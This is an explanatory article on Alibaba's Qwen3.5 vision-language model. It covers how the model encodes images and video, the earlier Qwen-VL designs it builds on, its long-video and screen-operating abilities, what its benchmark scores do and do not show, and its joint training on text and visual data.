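# Qwen3.5: joint training on text, images and video, two-hour video understanding, and agents that operate screens

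## What Qwen3.5 is and the terms needed to follow it

Qwen3.5 is a large AI model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. It continues Alibaba's Qwen line of language models, which generate text in response to text. Qwen3.5 also accepts images and video, which makes it a vision-language model. Alibaba released it on 16 February 2026 under the full name Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and had added seven smaller models to the series by 2 March, according to the Qwen team's GitHub repository. Without a size after it, the name Qwen3.5 means Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Alibaba followed it with Qwen3.6 in April, Qwen3.8 in August and the weights for a Qwen4 model in early December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

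The numbers in the name count parameters, the numerical values in a model that training adjusts. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion, of which about 17 billion are used in any one step (the "A" stands for "active"). Parameters are also called weights, and Qwen3.5 is an "open weights" model because Alibaba put all of them online for anyone to download. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, reported a download size of 807 gigabytes, close to the 794 gigabytes that 397 billion parameters would take up at two bytes each. This is too large for any ordinary computer, and the example commands in Qwen's model card (the page of specifications and advice published with the weights) spread the model over eight data-centre GPUs. Willison also noted compressed versions from the company Unsloth, the smallest of which is 94 gigabytes.

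The licence is Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification, as the news site The Decoder notes in *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals...* Alibaba did not release the training data. The chipmaker NVIDIA also hosts the model, and its model card, *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), lists the names and licences of the datasets as undisclosed. Outsiders can therefore run, inspect and retrain the model, but they cannot check the data it was trained on.

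Alibaba also sells access to Qwen3.5-Plus, a version it runs on its own servers. The Qwen researcher Junyang Lin, quoted by Willison, described Plus as the same 397-billion-parameter model with web search and a code interpreter added. A token is the unit a language model works in, often a word or a piece of one. Plus has a context window of one million tokens, which is the number it can take into account at once, input and output together. The open weights handle 262,144 tokens as released. Users can extend that to about a million by rescaling how the model encodes positions, but Qwen advises doing so only for long inputs, because the common implementations may make the model worse on short ones.

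In its launch announcement, Alibaba (2026) listed four things that Qwen3.5 can do with what it sees:

- operate smartphones and computers as a "visual agent";
- reason about visual problems, including scientific ones;
- analyse and summarise videos up to two hours long;
- turn hand-drawn sketches of a user interface into working front-end code.

Qwen3.5 outputs only text; a separate model, Qwen3.5-Omni, handles sound and speech. This limit matters most when the model works as a visual agent, because it can only write instructions, such as a request to click at a certain point. Other software, called the scaffold, has to take the screenshot, pass it to the model, read the instruction and perform the click. A model working in this way is called a GUI (graphical user interface) agent. RTHK's *Alibaba looks to beat benchmarks with Qwen push* (2026), a Reuters story from launch day, describes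 an ability to act independently across mobile and desktop apps, but that ability depends on the scaffold.

### One question about one photograph

The model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, has an example program from Qwen. It sends the model a photograph of some sweets with the question "What animal is on the candy?" Suppose the photograph is 1,280 by 960 pixels and the software doesn't resize it.

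A computer stores the photograph as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, or about 3.7 million numbers in all. The vision encoder is a network that turns these pixels into vectors (lists of numbers) that the language model can use. It works on square patches 16 pixels wide, so this photograph gives 80 by 60, or 4,800 patches. The patches then pass through 27 layers, or stages of calculation. Each layer takes in a list of vectors and outputs a revised list, and in the encoder each revision lets a patch's vector pick up information from other patches. By the end, the vector for a patch of brown pixels might carry some trace of being part of an ear. Finally, the encoder merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one vector. This leaves 40 by 30, or 1,200 vectors, called visual tokens, each covering an area of 32 by 32 pixels.

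The figures of 27 layers, 16 pixels and two-by-two merging come from Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* (2026), the documentation of the code that runs the model. They are default values modelled on smaller members of the series, and the settings file of one of those smaller models on Hugging Face has the same numbers. For the 397-billion-parameter model, Qwen's model card equates a video setting of 469,762,048 with 224k tokens. If the setting counts pixels and "k" means 1,024, each token covers exactly 2,048 pixels, or 32 by 32 pixels across a pair of frames. The size of a visual token therefore looks right for the large model. The number of encoder layers is probably right too, but it is inferred from the smaller models.

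Meanwhile, the software splits the question into text tokens, using a fixed vocabulary of about 248,000 pieces, and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. A placeholder marks where the photograph belongs, and the visual tokens, which have the same length as the text vectors, replace it. The language model then processes a single sequence of 1,200 vectors from the photograph and a dozen or so from the words. Each visual token also carries coordinates for its position in the picture. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds search models on two of the smaller Qwen3.5 models, describes the same arrangement.

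None of this was new in February 2026. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarizes Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model from 2025 that also passes visual input through an encoder and a merger, then into the language model's context like any other token. Alibaba presents early fusion as the new part, meaning that it trained the language model on visual and text tokens together from early on instead of adding vision to a finished text model.

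The language model has 60 layers. In each layer, every token first takes in information from the tokens before it, so the word "animal" in the question can take in information from the part of the photograph that shows the sweet. Three quarters of the layers do this with Gated DeltaNet, a design that keeps the computation for long inputs manageable. Each token then goes through a mixture of experts. The layer contains 512 small parallel networks, called experts, and sends each token through ten selected for it plus one that every token uses. Because the other experts stay idle, only 17 billion of the model's 397 billion parameters are active for any one token.

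After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, with a little randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again to get the next token. By default, Qwen3.5 writes out its reasoning before it replies, which Qwen calls thinking mode. The example program stops the model after 40 tokens, which would probably cut it off in the middle of its reasoning. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens for most queries.

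The photograph's 1,200 tokens fill less than half a percent of the open model's context window. On the hosted version, they cost about a twentieth of a cent at the launch price The Decoder gives, $0.40 per million input tokens. A long video is a series of thousands of such pictures, so its token count becomes a serious constraint.

All the parameters in this calculation got their values from training, which had two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the parameters after errors to improve the predictions. Alibaba says the pretraining material amounted to trillions of tokens of text, images and video. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.5*, attributes most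 of the post-training improvement over the previous generation, Qwen3, to a large increase in the number, difficulty and variety of these tasks.

### What a benchmark score measures

Most claims about how well Qwen3.5 does these things rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. For example, Alibaba reports that Qwen3.5 scores 85.0 on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, compared with 87.2 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 86.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

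Such a score depends on the model and also on its scaffold and settings: which tools it may use, how the prompt is worded, how long it may reason, and what happens when the context window fills up. Whoever runs the test chooses these, and Alibaba ran the tests for the launch scores. For some benchmarks, the company published two results for Qwen3.5, which show how much these choices can affect the score.

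| Benchmark | What changed between runs | Lower score | Higher score | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision (visual puzzles) | code interpreter off or on | 43.3 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| V* (small details in large images) | code interpreter off or on | 91.1 | 95.8 | 88.0 |
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | how the scaffold clears old search results | 69.0 | 78.6 | 59.2 |

A code interpreter lets the model write and run small programs while it answers, for instance to crop or enlarge part of a picture. This doesn't change the ranking on V*, but on BabyVision Qwen3.5 beats Gemini 3 Pro with the tool and loses without it. Alibaba does not state whether Gemini had a comparable tool. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, Alibaba's method favoured its rivals, because it ran its own model with one fixed prompt and counted the better of two runs for each rival.

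Comparisons with older Qwen models also need care. On SLAKE, a benchmark of questions about medical images, Qwen3.5 scores 79.9. Alibaba's launch post lists Qwen3-VL, the predecessor, at 54.7, but a copy of the model card lists it at 72.5. The improvement is about 25 points or 7, depending on the document. Neither document includes a reason for the difference, but most likely someone corrected a faulty run.

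NVIDIA's card reprints Alibaba's scores, with the lower SLAKE figure, so it is not a second measurement. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester cited by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave Qwen3.5 a score of 45 on its Intelligence Index, third among open-weight models at the time. The model also passed 58.2% of the visual tasks set by Roboflow, a computer-vision company, which put it 51st of 77 on a leaderboard last updated in July 2026. Roboflow's result looks much worse than Alibaba's, but both can be right because the tasks are different and the leaderboard presumably included many newer models by July.

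### What Alibaba has documented

AI developers often follow a release with a technical report, a long paper on the design, the data and the training. Alibaba promised one in its launch post, with more results on reinforcement learning. As far as the public record shows, it had not appeared by early December 2026. SemiAnalysis states that Alibaba has published no formal report. In its repository, which has entries up to mid-August, Qwen still asks people who use Qwen3.5 to cite the blog post, and researchers were doing so in November. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites full papers for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, two Chinese models from the same few weeks, but only the blog post for Qwen3.5. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also lists the post as the official source.

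Without a report, the available sources are the post, the press release, the model card, and the weights with their settings files and code. The settings and code specify the model's structure exactly, and anyone can check them against the weights. But they contain almost nothing about how the model was trained, such as what share of the training data was images or video, when in pretraining the visual material was introduced, or what happened in experiments that left it out. Alibaba has said only a sentence or two about those questions. Even the code documentation was thin, and Hugging Face's page for the model had the word "TODO" where a description would normally be.

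The closest thing to a formal paper on Qwen3.5 is the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which the Qwen team published in April about a related model that also handles sound. Omni reuses Qwen3.5's vision encoder, its way of splitting text into tokens and its general layer design, so the report fills in a few missing details about Qwen3.5. It lists the vision encoder as SigLIP2, the name of a family of Google image encoders, and describes the encoder's training data as a mixture of images and video. Other details do not apply to Qwen3.5. Omni's stated video limit is 400 seconds at one high-definition frame per second, far less than the two hours Alibaba claims for Qwen3.5.

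## 2024–2025: how earlier Qwen models were given sight, a sense of time and screen skills

Most of the steps in the example of the sweets come from three families of Alibaba models that preceded Qwen3.5, each described in a full paper. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) described models of 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters that accepted images of any size and videos of more than 20 minutes. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) followed. Later that year, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) described Qwen3.5's direct predecessor, whose largest version has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active.

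| | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for the vision encoder | an existing encoder (DFN) | trained from scratch | an existing encoder (SigLIP-2) |
| How the model gets the time of a frame | by counting frames | from positions tied to the clock | from written timestamps |
| Coordinates for places in an image | 0 to 1,000 | pixels | 0 to 1,000 |
| Pretraining with images and video | 1.4 trillion tokens | 4.1 trillion tokens | about 2.2 trillion tokens |

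Qwen3-VL dropped the in-house encoder and pixel coordinates that Qwen2.5-VL had introduced. It also adopted written timestamps, which the team had deliberately avoided in Qwen2.5-VL.

### An encoder, a merger and a finished language model

All three families combine a vision encoder, a small network called the merger, and a language model that Alibaba had already trained on text. Adding vision to a finished language model is called late fusion.

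For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba continued training the SigLIP-2 image encoder on images of many sizes. Most versions of Qwen3-VL use an encoder with about 400 million parameters, and the two smallest use one with 300 million. The extra training seems to have helped. The team attached the original SigLIP-2 and its own version to the same small language model and trained each pair on 1.5 trillion tokens. With Alibaba's version, the score rose from 58.7 to 66.1 on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs, but only from 65.3 to 67.0 on InfoVQA, which uses infographics.

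The merger joins four neighbouring vectors from the encoder end to end and passes them through a two-layer network, which produces one vector of the length the language model takes as input. With the 14-pixel patches that Wang and colleagues used, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 64 merged vectors plus a start marker and an end marker, or 66 tokens in total. Many earlier models resized every image to a fixed size such as this one, which can make small print unreadable. Qwen2-VL kept each image close to its original size, so larger images produced more tokens.

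At first the merger's output means nothing to the language model, because nobody has trained the two to work together. Alibaba therefore trained Qwen3-VL in four stages:

| Stage | Parts that training changed | Tokens | Longest sequence | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | merger only | 67 billion | 8,192 | image captions, facts about pictured things, text in images |
| 1 | all | about 1 trillion | 8,192 | plain text, web pages and books with pictures, visual questions, a little video |
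| 2 | all | about 1 trillion | 32,768 | more plain text, much more video and agent tasks |
| 3 | all | 100 billion | 262,144 | long videos and long documents |

The usual reason for starting with the merger alone is to protect the language model. If training changed all three parts from the start, the language model would adjust to the untrained merger's meaningless output and could lose some of what it had learned from text. Once the merger's output is usable, training can safely change all three together.

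Only the last stage, with less than 5% of the tokens, has sequences long enough to hold half an hour of video. The team later added videos up to two hours long in supervised fine-tuning (training on example questions with good answers). Qwen3-VL's total of about 2.2 trillion tokens is roughly half that of Qwen2.5-VL, but the two aren't directly comparable because Qwen2.5-VL's total includes 1.5 trillion tokens used to train the encoder alone, while Qwen3-VL's seems to leave out the extra training of SigLIP-2.

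During this training, Wang and colleagues scored Qwen2-VL's predictions only on text tokens, so the model did not learn to predict pictures. A picture affected the training only through the words around it, for example by making the next word of a caption easier to predict.

The main worry with late fusion is that it makes the model worse at text. Alibaba mixed plain text into the training of Qwen3-VL and changed how much each example counts, so that neither text nor visual material would dominate. The largest model is ahead of the text-only Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 on 5 of 17 language benchmarks when both answer directly, and on 3 of 22 when both use thinking mode. These scores do not support the team's claim, in the same report, that it beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. Most of the gaps are small, such as 81.8 against 83.0 on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but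 some are larger. In thinking mode, Qwen3-VL scores 77.4 on a set of competition mathematics problems and the text model scores 83.9.

The text-only model had its own later training, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how much adding vision weakened text performance. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL easily beats the original Qwen3-32B on text, probably because its late-stage training was better. Still, Alibaba had some reason to try another method. Qwen3.5 kept the three parts but, by Alibaba's account, moved to early fusion.

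### DeepStack: more visual detail without more tokens

The last layer of an encoder may lose details that earlier layers kept, such as the exact shape of a thin pen stroke. One remedy is to give the language model more visual tokens, but that lengthens the input and slows processing.

In *DeepStack* (2024), researchers at Fudan University and Microsoft gave a language model high-resolution visual detail without lengthening its input. They fed it a low-resolution version of the picture as usual, then added vectors from a high-resolution version to the visual tokens between the model's early layers. If X is the list of ordinary visual tokens, P₁ the first layer and X₁ the first batch of extra vectors, the next layer receives P₁(X) + X₁, which is the same length as X. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.7 points on average over nine benchmarks.

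For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba took the extra vectors from three intermediate layers of the encoder instead of from a second, larger picture. The model passes each set through its own merger and adds one result after each of the first three layers of the language model. A photograph of 1,200 visual tokens therefore brings 3,600 additional vectors but still takes up 1,200 places in the context window.

To test DeepStack, the team trained an internal 15-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, with and without it. DeepStack raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 74.7 to 76.0. Reading tasks improved more than most, with InfoVQA rising from 71.9 to 74.2 and DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, from 89.5 to 91.1.

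Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested how much a finished Qwen3-VL relies on these extra vectors. They recoloured a red object blue in a photograph, sent the blue version through one route (the ordinary input or the extra vectors) and the original through the other, and asked the model what colour the object was. When the blue version went through the ordinary input, the 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer to blue in 81 of 124 cases and the 32-billion-parameter model in 93 of 126. When it went through the extra vectors, neither model changed any answers. Replacing the extra vectors with zeros lowered the smaller model's accuracy on a further 1,000 photographs only slightly, from 72.5% to 72.2%.

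The extra vectors matter more when the main image is poor. On synthetic pictures of striped shapes, conflicting extra vectors changed 20% of the larger model's answers when the main image was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. When both the main image and the extra vectors were heavily blurred, both models lost 50 points of accuracy. Restoring sharp extra vectors recovered 48 of them in the larger model but only 8 in the smaller one.

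On documents, where Alibaba reported some of its best gains, restoring the extra vectors recovered at most 3 of the roughly 50 points lost to low resolution. Both results can be right, because Alibaba compared models trained with and without DeepStack, whereas Du and colleagues altered the inputs of models that were already trained. The extra vectors may help a model more while it is learning to read than when it reads after training.

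### How a token gets its place in a picture and a video

Language models combine tokens through attention. For each pair of tokens, a layer uses a vector from each to calculate a score for how much one should draw on the other. By itself this score ignores order, so the model needs a way to encode position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

Qwen uses rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a flat surface, and rotates the point by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. If q and k are the two vectors and m and n their positions, the score is

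qᵀ R(n − m) k,

where R stands for the rotation. Only the distance between the tokens matters, not where they are in the text.

Each pair of numbers rotates at its own frequency. A vector of 128 numbers has 64 pairs, and pair i rotates by 1,000,000^(−2i/128) radians per position, for i from 0 to 63. The fastest pair completes a turn in about 6 positions and the slowest in about 5 million. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring positions, while slow pairs distinguish nearby positions from distant ones.

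One position number per token suits text but not pictures. If the software numbers the 1,200 tokens of the photograph of the sweets row by row, a token and the one directly below it end up 40 positions apart. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced multimodal RoPE, or MRoPE, in Qwen2-VL. Every token gets three numbers, for time, height and width, and each number sets the rotation of its own share of the pairs. For a text token the three numbers are equal, so the scheme treats plain text as before.

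An example input has three words, then a tiny video, then one more word. The video has two pairs of frames, and each pair gives a two-by-two grid of visual tokens.

| Tokens | Time | Height | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| three words | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| frame pair 1 (four tokens) | 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| frame pair 2 (four tokens) | 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| next word | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After a picture or video, numbering resumes at one more than the highest number so far. The eight visual tokens therefore take up two positions instead of eight, and the photograph of the sweets takes up 40 instead of 1,200. Using fewer positions helps the model handle inputs longer than those in its training.

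Qwen2-VL encoded time, height and width with rotations of different frequencies, and time got the fastest. The first 32 of the 128 numbers served time, and the next two blocks of 48 served the two directions in the image (*HoPE*, 2025). Time therefore had pairs 0 to 15, the slowest of which completes a turn in about 160 positions. Qwen2-VL sampled two frames per second and grouped them in pairs, so one position was one second, and every rotation that encoded time came full circle within about 2 minutes and 40 seconds. *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly from the Qwen team, argues that this makes attention fade too quickly over a long video. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) treats the difference in frequency between height and width as a problem for finding things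 on a screen.

Qwen2-VL had no measure of how fast events happened in a video, because its time position went up by one for each pair of frames, whether the pairs were one second apart or ten. Qwen2.5-VL tied the position to real time. If one unit stands for one second, pairs sampled every ten seconds get the positions 0, 10, 20 and so on, and the model can learn the pace of events from the gaps.

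The team later found two faults in this scheme. It gives long videos very large time numbers with wide gaps between them, which the team reports made the model worse at following long stretches of time. With one pair every ten seconds, for example, a two-hour video needs only 720 pairs, but its time numbers run to 7,190. The scheme was also expensive, because the model learned it well only from training videos sampled evenly at many different frame rates.

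**Interleaving and written timestamps.** Qwen3-VL fixes each problem separately. Interleaved MRoPE assigns the rotations in turn: pair 0 to time, pair 1 to height, pair 2 to width, pair 3 to time again. Time, height and width therefore each get a mixture of fast and slow rotations. To give the model clock time, the software inserts a short text such as "3.0 seconds" before the visual tokens of each group of frames. The training data also had times in hours, minutes and seconds. The timestamps take up some extra tokens, but a model asked when a dog jumps can copy the time written next to the right frames instead of working it out from rotations.

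The evidence for interleaving is thinner than the team's description of it. Huang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model several times on about 2 million examples, changing only the position encoding. These are the average scores, where "grounding" means finding the place in an image that a description refers to:

| Position encoding | Images | Video | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
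| plain numbering, as for text | 65.69 | 51.64 | 73.48 |
| original MRoPE | 65.18 | 51.51 | 73.69 |
| interleaved MRoPE | 65.87 | 51.29 | 74.40 |
| interleaved MRoPE with reset | 66.65 | 52.36 | 75.85 |

The original MRoPE was no better overall than plain numbering. Interleaving alone improved results slightly on images and grounding but not on video. Video results improved only with the reset, which restarts the height and width numbers from zero for each picture or video. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* credits interleaving with much better long-range modelling of video and does not mention a reset. The experiment used sequences of at most 32,768 tokens, so it could have missed a benefit for much longer videos. But *HoPE* gives a mathematical argument that no way of dividing up the frequencies, including giving time the slowest ones, is reliable over very long inputs.

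Another weakness is that, in the small example, the word at (5, 5, 5) is closer to the bottom-right token of a frame, at (3, 4, 4), than to the top-left one, at (3, 3, 3), although a word has no place in the picture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, show that no single set of coordinates can remove this bias and also keep the layout of the picture. They avoid it by using one set of coordinates when image tokens attend to each other and another when words attend to image tokens. Positions within the picture helped the model find small things, but the offsets between words and picture added little and sometimes did harm.

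The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) and the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describe models that also put the time in text before each frame. MOSS-VL samples between 1 and 16 frames per second depending on how much is moving, so a frame's number in the sequence is a poor guide to its time. Alibaba's ablations (tests that remove one component) cover the encoder and DeepStack but not the timestamps, so it is unknown how much the timestamps contributed to Qwen3-VL.

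### Finding one frame in two hours of video

Alibaba's claim about two-hour videos predates Qwen3.5. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a "needle in a haystack" test of the non-thinking version of the 235-billion-parameter model. The testers inserted one distinctive frame, the needle, at different points in long videos, and the model had to find it and answer a question about it. The software sampled one frame per second and adjusted the resolution to keep the number of visual tokens within a fixed limit.

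The model scored 100% on videos of up to 30 minutes, or about 256,000 tokens, the longest input used in its training. It scored 99.5% on videos of about two hours, or one million tokens, after the team extended its position encoding with a method called YaRN.

These figures also show how much detail the model received. Half an hour at one frame per second is 1,800 frames, or 900 pairs, which leaves about 290 tokens per pair. If each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, as in Qwen3.5, a widescreen frame was about 730 by 410 pixels. That is enough to recognise a scene or a large caption, but probably not to read small print.

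The result is good evidence that the model can use information from any point in a two-hour video, but weak evidence that it can follow a film. The needle stands out from everything around it, the question indicates what to look for, and one frame contains the whole answer, so the model can and should ignore the other 7,199 frames.

Now suppose the question is why a character lies to her sister at the end of a film. The answer may depend on a letter in the tenth minute, a phone call in the fiftieth and a glance in the ninetieth. None of these looks important alone, and the question doesn't mention them. The model has to pick out the right scenes, recognise the same people in different clothes, keep the events in order and combine them. If an answer needs five such steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only about 59% of the time. The model may also miss a half-second glance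 because it falls between two sampled frames.

The encoder's design adds to the difficulty. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL and found that no attention passed between different frame pairs in any of the encoder's 32 layers. The encoder processes each pair of frames separately, so the language model has to make every connection between pairs. Qwen3-VL has a different encoder, but the team describes nothing in it that would link one pair to the next.

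Scores on broader tests are consistent with this. On LVBench, a benchmark of questions about very long videos, the Qwen3-VL model that scored 99.5% on the needle test scored 67.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.0 in thinking mode, although the team could give it only 512 frames per video and allowed Qwen3-VL up to 2,048. LVBench also has harder questions about details, so difficulty following events doesn't explain the whole gap between 99.5 and 67.7. Even 2,048 frames spread over a two-hour video is only one frame every three and a half seconds.

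The training data may also play a part. To describe long videos, Alibaba had its own captioning models describe short stretches, then combined these into a longer account with timestamps. This costs little and produces descriptions that few people would write by hand. But if the captioning models miss a connection between distant scenes, the finished description will probably leave it out too.

### Learning to operate a screen

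Wang and colleagues already treated phone use as a loop of actions and screenshots in Qwen2-VL. In their example, the user wants to find a nearby pizza restaurant in the map app, and the prompt lists the actions the model may take, such as "Home" or "Tap" with a pair of coordinates. The first screenshot shows e-mails, so the model writes that it must return to the home screen and find the app, and calls Home. Software carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. The model then calls Tap at (348, 291), and the loop continues until the model reports that it has found the restaurant.

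Both coordinates run from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the screen. On a phone with 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, the software would convert (348, 291) to a tap 376 pixels from the left and 698 from the top.

With Qwen2.5-VL, the team switched to real pixel coordinates so that the model would learn how large things are. Qwen3-VL returned to a scale of 0 to 1,000. The team's reasons were that this scale works better across different image resolutions and shapes, and that the output is easier to use. For example, a button in the middle of a screen 1,920 pixels wide has a horizontal pixel coordinate of 960. If the software shrinks the screenshot to 1,280 pixels wide before passing it to the model, the coordinate becomes 640, and anyone using the answer has to know about the shrinking. On the 0 to 1,000 scale, the coordinate is 500 in both cases. The scale is somewhat less precise, however. In whole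 numbers, one step on a screen 3,840 pixels wide is nearly 4 pixels, which hardly matters for a button but could matter for placing a cursor between two letters.

To use a screen, a model has to know what is on it and what to do next, and Alibaba made different data for each. To teach Qwen3-VL what is on a screen, the team gathered screens from desktop computers, phones and websites. It used the screens' metadata, parsing software and human annotators to produce three kinds of task: describing a single element, describing everything on a screen, and grounding (giving the coordinates of the elements that match a description). With Qwen2.5-VL, the team had noted that descriptions teach the model to understand an interface, while grounding teaches it to connect an element's appearance with its function.

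The models learned to decide what to do from records of whole tasks, with a screenshot and an action at each step. The Qwen2.5-VL records came partly from public datasets and partly from agent software working in virtual environments. The team rewrote them all in one format, with a shared set of actions for phones, websites and desktops. For Qwen3-VL, the team produced the records with what it calls a self-evolving framework, and people checked selected ones. The name suggests a loop in which a model attempts tasks and its better attempts become training data for the next version. The team does not say how large this data is.

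A record of someone using a screen shows which button they pressed but not why. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* describes how the team added reasons. Human and AI annotators were given the overall task, the screens from before and after each action, and the action itself marked on the screenshot. They wrote down the intention behind the action, and another model filtered out poor explanations. According to the team, this keeps Qwen2.5-VL from merely memorising the recorded clicks. But because the annotators already knew the right action and its result, their explanations show why a step makes sense, not how to find it on an unfamiliar screen. For Qwen3-VL, the team also added reasoning about planning and about noticing and correcting mistakes.

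Alibaba used reinforcement learning to teach the model a related skill, calling tools while it examines an image. Early versions learned to make only one tool call, however hard the task was, because that was enough to earn the reward. The team then added a reward based on how the number of calls compared with an estimate of how many the task needed.

The largest Qwen3-VL scored 61.8 in thinking mode on ScreenSpot Pro, a grounding benchmark. On OSWorld, where a model has to complete whole tasks on a working desktop, it scored 38.1, while the much smaller 32-billion-parameter version scored 41.0. The team writes that this beats current vision-language models, but its results table lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 44.4.

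## February 2026: training on text, images and video together

Alibaba says it moved from late to early fusion for Qwen3.5. This changes how much a language model has learned before it is first trained on images. In late fusion, the model has already learned a great deal about robins from text. When it is then trained on a photograph captioned "a robin on a fence", it has to connect the photograph to what it learned earlier. An early-fusion model is trained on photographs of robins while it is still learning the word.

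*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, argues for early fusion because late fusion forces visual information into representations that the model learned for language. The main advantage of late fusion is lower cost, since a developer can reuse a text model it already has.

Alibaba Cloud's post on Qwen3.5 describes pretraining in a few lines, which mention early fusion, many more visual and text tokens than Qwen3 had, stricter filtering, and additional scientific and video data. The post's only figure for the total amount of training data, "tens of trillions of tokens", is in a passage about 8-bit arithmetic. Alibaba has not disclosed the data mixture or whether the language model was trained from scratch, and it has not published a comparison with a late-fusion version of the same model.

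A model can be called "native" even if its training began with text alone. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the word for its model and reports mixing text and vision at a constant ratio throughout training. But that joint training started from a nearly finished version of Kimi K2, a text model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and ran for about 15 trillion more. Images were therefore introduced about halfway through the language model's total training. Alibaba's wording suggests that Qwen3.5's training included images earlier, but doesn't rule out a text-only phase before that.

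### The encoder that Qwen3.5 kept

Qwen3.5 still has a separate vision encoder, so "native" does not mean that a single network takes in raw pixels. The encoder's design is almost the same as Qwen3-VL's. The source code, by the Qwen team and Hugging Face (2025), defines Qwen3.5's encoder as Qwen3-VL's encoder, then removes the list of layers that DeepStack draws on and the extra mergers that process their output. In Qwen3-VL, those layers are numbers 8, 16 and 24 by default, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3-VL-Moe*. Qwen3.5 passes only the encoder's final output to the language model.

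This code is for the smaller Qwen3.5 models without a mixture of experts. The documentation for the mixture-of-experts models, Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 Moe* (2026), also lists separate settings for text and vision and a separate vision model, so the 397-billion-parameter model almost certainly has the same arrangement. Qwen calls this model a "Causal Language Model with Vision Encoder" and gives a command that runs it without the encoder, which frees memory for people who only need text.

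The encoder is tiny compared with the language model. The default settings in the Hugging Face documentation give it 27 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers, which each layer expands to 4,304 and shrinks again. Ignoring small terms, the number of parameters is

27 × (4 × 1,152² + 2 × 1,152 × 4,304) ≈ 411 million,

or about 0.1% of Qwen3.5's total. This matches the SigLIP-2 encoder in most versions of Qwen3-VL, and the Omni report names the same family, so this part of the model had probably learned to process images before joint training began. Early fusion describes how the language model learned, and the encoder may have had much the same start as before.

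Alibaba has not explained why it dropped DeepStack. Du and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL, once trained, hardly used the extra vectors on ordinary photographs, so Alibaba may have seen little benefit in keeping them. A language model that trains with visual tokens for longer may need less help extracting detail from them. Removing DeepStack also simplifies the training system, because the encoder no longer has to supply data to several layers of the language model.

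### Training at nearly the speed of text

If including pictures slows training, early fusion slows most of the run, while late fusion slows only the final stages.

The slowdown comes from uneven work across GPUs. A model of this size is spread over many of them, often in a pipeline, where one group computes the first few layers and passes the results to the next. Developers usually put the vision encoder in the first group. The encoder is idle when a batch is all text, but it takes so long to process a batch full of video that the other groups have to wait. For each visual token, Qwen3.5's encoder runs four patches through about 0.41 billion parameters. That takes roughly a tenth as much arithmetic as running the token through the language model's 17 billion active parameters, and attention between patches adds more.

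Alibaba Cloud reports that it divided the vision and language parts among GPUs in different ways and overlapped their work. On a mixture of text, images and video, training reached nearly 100% of the throughput (tokens processed per second) of text-only training. The post has no further detail, but the Kimi team describes a system with the same aim. Each training step has three parts:

1. Every GPU has a copy of the encoder, and the software divides the images evenly among them. The GPUs keep only the encoder's final output and discard the intermediate results to save memory.
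2. The language model trains on the visual and text tokens with the same division of work as for pure text.
3. The GPUs run the encoder again to recover the discarded results, then use them to adjust the encoder's parameters.

*Kimi K2.5* reports that this system is 90% as efficient as text-only training. Alibaba's figure is higher, but the two are hard to compare because neither company states how many images were in the data it measured with.

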